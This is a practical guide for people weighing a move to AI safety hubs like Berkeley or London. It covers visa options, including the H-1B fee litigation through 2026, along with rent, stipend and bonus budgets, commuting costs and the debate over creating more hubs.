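A well-timed trip can be a very efficient way to meet people. MATS fellows in winter 2023–24 rated EA Global: Bay Area, a conference people can fly in for, highest among networking events. They were less happy with a lunch at FAR Labs, because there were too many fellows for the number of people who worked there. Visitors will probably learn more at events where the people they want to meet outnumber them.

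A good conference is a poor guide to living in the city where it takes place. An organiser of events for rationalists, a community that overlaps with AI safety, says he has seen several people move to Berkeley after a wonderful weekend at a conference there, then discover that about half of their new friends lived in places like Austin, Seattle or New York. The others had jobs or lived an inconvenient train ride away. He suggests finding out where the people you talked to live before choosing a city. He chose Boston after spending most of his time at events in New York with people from Boston.

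A trial stay is more informative if it resembles ordinary life, with a desk arranged in advance, an ordinary rented room, and normal working weeks when no conference is on. A month is long enough to notice whether conversations at the office change what you work on, and whether you would still go in after the novelty wore off. If most of the useful conversations are scheduled video calls, you could have had them at home.

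## Counting the costs and checking whether you can move

Anyone who wants to stay in a hub after a visit needs the legal right to work in that country. People without that right have reason to check visa options before rents, because being unable to get a visa can rule out a city however affordable it is.

### Working in the United States

The H-1B is the main US visa for skilled employees. The employer applies for it, and the job must require at least a bachelor's degree or the equivalent, according to the law firm Duane Morris. The government offers 65,000 of these visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Reuters' *US proposes upping H-1B visa fee to more than $100,000* (2026). Employers can register candidates for the visa lottery only once a year, in March, National Law Review reports. Someone who gets an offer from a San Francisco lab in April 2027 would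 normally have to wait for the March 2028 lottery, and could start work in October 2028 at the earliest.

The lottery now also gives more entries to candidates whose salary is high for their occupation and area, so a newcomer on an entry-level wage has worse odds than a senior colleague.

In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B petitions. The payment mainly affected people applying from abroad. It generally didn't apply to people already in the US who changed from another visa, according to Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2025, updated September 2026). Reuters reported in August that only about 70 employers had paid, which suggests that most employers would rather avoid such a hire than pay the fee.

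The latest rulings, up to early October 2026, prevent the government from collecting the money:

- On 8 June, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled in favour of 20 states that had challenged the payment, as CBS News reported in *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*.
- On 24 July, an appeals court refused to suspend his order, according to Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*.
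- On 18 September, the president issued a new proclamation, The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026). It extends the policy to 21 September 2027, but Brown Immigration Law expected the court order to keep blocking the payment.
- By 1 October, a second federal judge had also ruled against the policy, as Ramesh (2026) reported in *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*.

The payment could still return. The Department of Homeland Security plans to collect it if a higher court lifts the order, according to the law firm Adams and Reese. Another federal judge has upheld the payment, and that case is also under appeal, according to the employment law firm Littler.

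A separate proposal could affect more people. In August, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition that falls under the annual cap. This would include petitions for foreign students already in the US, which were mostly exempt from the 2025 payment. Reuters reported that the rule could be final by the end of 2026, in time for the March 2027 lottery. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026), the government is also considering a $100,000 fee for Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign graduates of US universities work temporarily after their degree. An applicant should ask whether the employer would still sponsor them if either fee took effect.

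Klasko Immigration Law Partners warned that an employee who travels could be caught abroad if the courts revived the payment. The clearest danger is leaving the US while an application to change or extend a visa is pending, which triggers the payment under the 2025 rules. Someone in that position should speak to an immigration lawyer before booking a flight, even for a short conference.

### Nonprofits and fellowships

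Universities, nonprofit research organisations and some government research bodies can file H-1B petitions outside the lottery and at any time of year, according to NNU Immigration's *H1B Cap Exempt Guide*. The proposed $103,265 fee wouldn't apply to these cap-exempt petitions. This gives some Berkeley nonprofits a big advantage over frontier labs in hiring from abroad.

Not every nonprofit qualifies, since officials examine the job's duties, the organisation's funding and its links to other institutions. The exemption is also tied to the job, so someone who later moved from a nonprofit to a frontier lab would normally have to enter the lottery, and the lab might have to pay the new fee.

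The H-1B is a poor fit for fellows because many aren't employees, and a visa with a March lottery and an October start is too slow for a 12-week programme. The J-1 exchange visa usually suits them better. It has no lottery, and an organisation approved by the State Department sponsors the visitor for a fixed period of research or training. Some J-1 holders must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B, unless they get a waiver. A fellow who hopes to take a US job afterwards should check whether this rule applies before accepting the visa.

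Visa problems don't rule out a fellowship. MATS accepts people of all nationalities, and about half of its fellows are international, although many of them may work in London.

### Working in the UK

The Skilled Worker visa suits employees. It requires an offer from a licensed sponsor for a job that is in an eligible occupation and meets a minimum salary. There is no lottery, so a candidate can apply as soon as the employer has completed its part. Changing employer usually means a new application. A fellowship that pays only a stipend is unlikely to qualify.

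The Global Talent visa doesn't require a job offer, but most applicants need an approved body to endorse them as a leader or potential leader in a field such as research or digital technology. Holders can take a job, live on a grant or change employers freely, so the visa would suit independent researchers and fellows as well as employees. Getting endorsed is the main difficulty for newcomers, who may not yet have the publications or references. Fellows who can't get the visa should ask their programme which one it can arrange.

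London looks easier for someone who needs a visa. Timaeus, which has offices in both cities, can sponsor visas for London but only "in some cases" for Berkeley. Visa fees and minimum salaries change often in both countries, so applicants should check the official immigration pages shortly before accepting an offer.

### Finding a realistic rent

Official rent figures for the three places measure different things. The US housing department's Fair Market Rents estimate the cost of renting a modest home, including basic utilities, by number of bedrooms. The figure for Berkeley covers a much wider area around Oakland, and the one for San Francisco also covers neighbouring counties. Britain's Office for National Statistics publishes average private rents for each London borough, but these include people who have rented the same home for years, and new arrivals often pay more than the average.

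Current listings are a better guide for one person's budget. It helps to price the kind of home you would live in, because a shared house and a one-bedroom flat can lead to opposite conclusions. One person spending a few months in San Francisco estimated that living there cost only about $1,100 a month more than in their usual European city, but they slept in a very cheap shared flat. More than half of the difference was for membership of a shared office. By contrast, someone who bought a one-bedroom flat in Sheffield for £70,000 thinks housing in London costs three to six times as much.

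The budgets for a fellow and an employee use assumed rents, not averages, so readers should replace them with prices from current listings.

### Living on a fellowship stipend

MATS paid fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks in summer 2026, or $1,250 a week, and covered housing, meals and travel. The table shows a monthly budget in Berkeley at that rate, with free housing and after it ends. It assumes a single US resident who earns the same amount all year and pays 2026 federal and California income tax.

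| Per month | Free housing | Room at $1,500 | Flat at $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $5,400 | $5,400 | $5,400 |
| Income tax | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| Rent | $0 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Left for everything else | $4,800 | $3,300 | $2,300 |

A fellow who counts as self-employed would have about $700 a month less because of Social Security and Medicare contributions. Foreign fellows may pay different taxes. Fellows should check whether anyone is withholding tax, because if nobody is, they may face a large bill the following year.

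The stipend is comfortable while housing is free, and it should still cover a room in a shared house afterwards. Renting the flat would be tighter, since it leaves $2,300 for food, transport, health insurance and any debts.

The bigger problem is that the stipend may end at the same time as the housing. Even a fellow who saved the entire $15,000 could live in Berkeley for only five months on $3,000 a month, or less than four months on $4,000. That is a short time to find a job in a field with few entry-level openings. The funded MATS extension postpones this problem for those who get it. Others may be better off job-hunting from a cheaper city, because most early interviews take place by video.

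### Does a 25% bonus cover the move?

In its spring 2026 hiring round, Timaeus offered salaries of $80,000 to $200,000, depending on location and seniority. The top figure includes the 25% colocation bonus for staff near its offices in Berkeley, London or Melbourne. Without the bonus, the top salary would be $160,000.

For a single employee in Berkeley, the extra $40,000 shrinks quickly:

| | Per year |
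|---|---|
| Bonus | $40,000 |
| Federal income tax | $9,600 |
| California income tax | $3,700 |
| Social Security, Medicare and state disability insurance | $2,600 |
| Left over | $24,100 |

That leaves about $2,000 a month. Someone moving from a $1,500 flat elsewhere in California to a $3,500 flat in Berkeley would spend all of it on the extra rent, with nothing left for other costs that go up. Sharing a house would probably leave them better off. A family that needs two extra bedrooms could easily lose money.

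Someone moving from a state with no income tax, such as Texas, would be left with less, because they would also start paying California tax and disability insurance on the first $160,000, roughly $12,600 a year. Only about $950 a month of the bonus would be left to cover higher rent.

In London, tax takes about half of the bonus. If Timaeus paid the same top salary there and a pound cost $1.30, around £1,300 a month of the bonus would be left after income tax and National Insurance. Someone moving from a £900-a-month flat in Sheffield could pay up to £2,200 a month in London and still cover the extra rent with the bonus.

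Junior staff gain less from a percentage bonus than senior staff do, though they pay the same rent. On a base salary of $80,000, a 25% bonus adds $20,000 a year, or about $1,000 a month after tax in California. If the aim is to cover housing, a fixed payment would be fairer to junior staff.

Timaeus also pays contractors an extra 30% in place of benefits. A remote contractor's higher rate can therefore be worth no more than an employee's salary, since the contractor may have to pay for health insurance, a pension and time off. Subtracting the cost of those benefits from the contractor's rate makes the two offers easier to compare.

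### Coming in one week a month

Keeping a home elsewhere avoids the higher rent but adds travel costs. If each trip to San Francisco costs $300 for a return flight and $1,000 for five nights in a hotel, twelve trips a year would cost $15,600, or $1,300 a month. For someone who pays for their own trips, travelling is cheaper than moving only if moving would add more than $1,300 a month to their rent and other living costs.

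The answer is different for shorter journeys. With a £100 return train fare and four nights at £120 each, a monthly trip from Sheffield to London would cost £580, or about £7,000 a year. Staying with friends would cut the yearly cost to £1,200. Someone crossing an ocean every month might pay several times as much as the Sheffield commuter and lose a day or more to each journey.

A person who lives abroad still needs permission to work during the weeks they spend in the office, and a tourist visa normally doesn't give it.

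### Costs that don't show up in rent

If a partner gives up a $60,000 salary to move to Berkeley, the household loses more than the $40,000 bonus adds. Visa rules may prolong the loss. An H-1B worker's spouse usually can't work in the US at first, while the partner of someone on a Skilled Worker visa can generally work in the UK if the visa holder's job allows dependants. Couples should look into both careers before either person accepts an offer.

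Children add childcare costs and make a small flat less practical. Moving may also take a family away from grandparents who help for free. Someone who looks after an elderly parent may be unable to spend even one week a month away without paying for care.

Friendships are harder to put a monetary value on. A newcomer can meet researchers quickly in Berkeley, but finding friends who would help during an illness or after a job loss takes much longer. This support matters most to people with little money, so they may sensibly turn down a move that a richer candidate would gladly make.

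### Who gets shut out

Critics of hub hiring argue that these costs exclude people who would do the work well. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* focuses on mid-career people, who may be convinced that the work matters but can't move as easily as recent graduates. The field then loses experienced engineers and managers, as well as people who might have founded organisations.

In another essay, someone who wanted remote alignment jobs to exist argued that employers may not notice whom they are missing. Employers tend to look for prestigious credentials or earlier alignment research. People without much money are less likely to have either, and they have little reason to spend their evenings on alignment research if every job requires a move. Employers could then mistake their absence from the applicant pool for a lack of talent. The writer admitted not knowing how many such people there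 are or how good they would be.

The argument is plausible, but an employer that hires remotely might find better candidates and still get less done if its team works less well apart. The argument is also weaker for newcomers, who need more supervision.

Defenders of hubs reply that rent is small compared with the value of better work. One argues that a person can cut their spending only to zero, but the right city might multiply their earnings or impact many times. This is a good reason not to reject an excellent job over a few hundred dollars a month. It is much less persuasive for someone without an offer, who would certainly pay the rent but might not have more impact, and it doesn't help people who can't get a visa.

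### Would more hubs help?

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes opening shared offices in more cities, such as Seattle, Dallas and Atlanta. The offices would house new organisations, independent researchers, students, and remote employees or whole teams from organisations elsewhere. They could also run events for people considering a career change.

The essay also argues that spreading out would reduce groupthink, because AI safety groups in Britain and the Bay Area already have different priorities and the debate between them improves both. That is some evidence for having more than one large hub. A small office in Dallas might not add the same independence, particularly if most of its members worked for employers in Berkeley and depended on the same funders.

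The essay also lists serious objections. A good office costs money and takes time from organisers who could be doing something else valuable. It is hard to justify without local researchers, who may not appear until there is an office. An office could also draw people away from places where they would achieve more together.

Existing hubs are hard to leave. According to one forum commenter, the early AI risk nonprofit MIRI considered moving from the Bay Area to Bellingham, a cheaper city in Washington state, but decided against it because the established community was too important. An organisation that leaves alone bears most of the disadvantages itself, even if the field as a whole would be better off somewhere cheaper.

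The objection that offices elsewhere weaken the hubs applies mainly to people who would otherwise move. An office in Seattle for engineers with children at school there takes few people away from Berkeley, because most of them weren't planning to move. It would make sense to start with a few desks for people who already work remotely, then expand if employers begin hiring in the city. For someone who can't move, joining such a group, or starting one with two or three other remote workers, has fewer drawbacks than waiting for a full hub to open.
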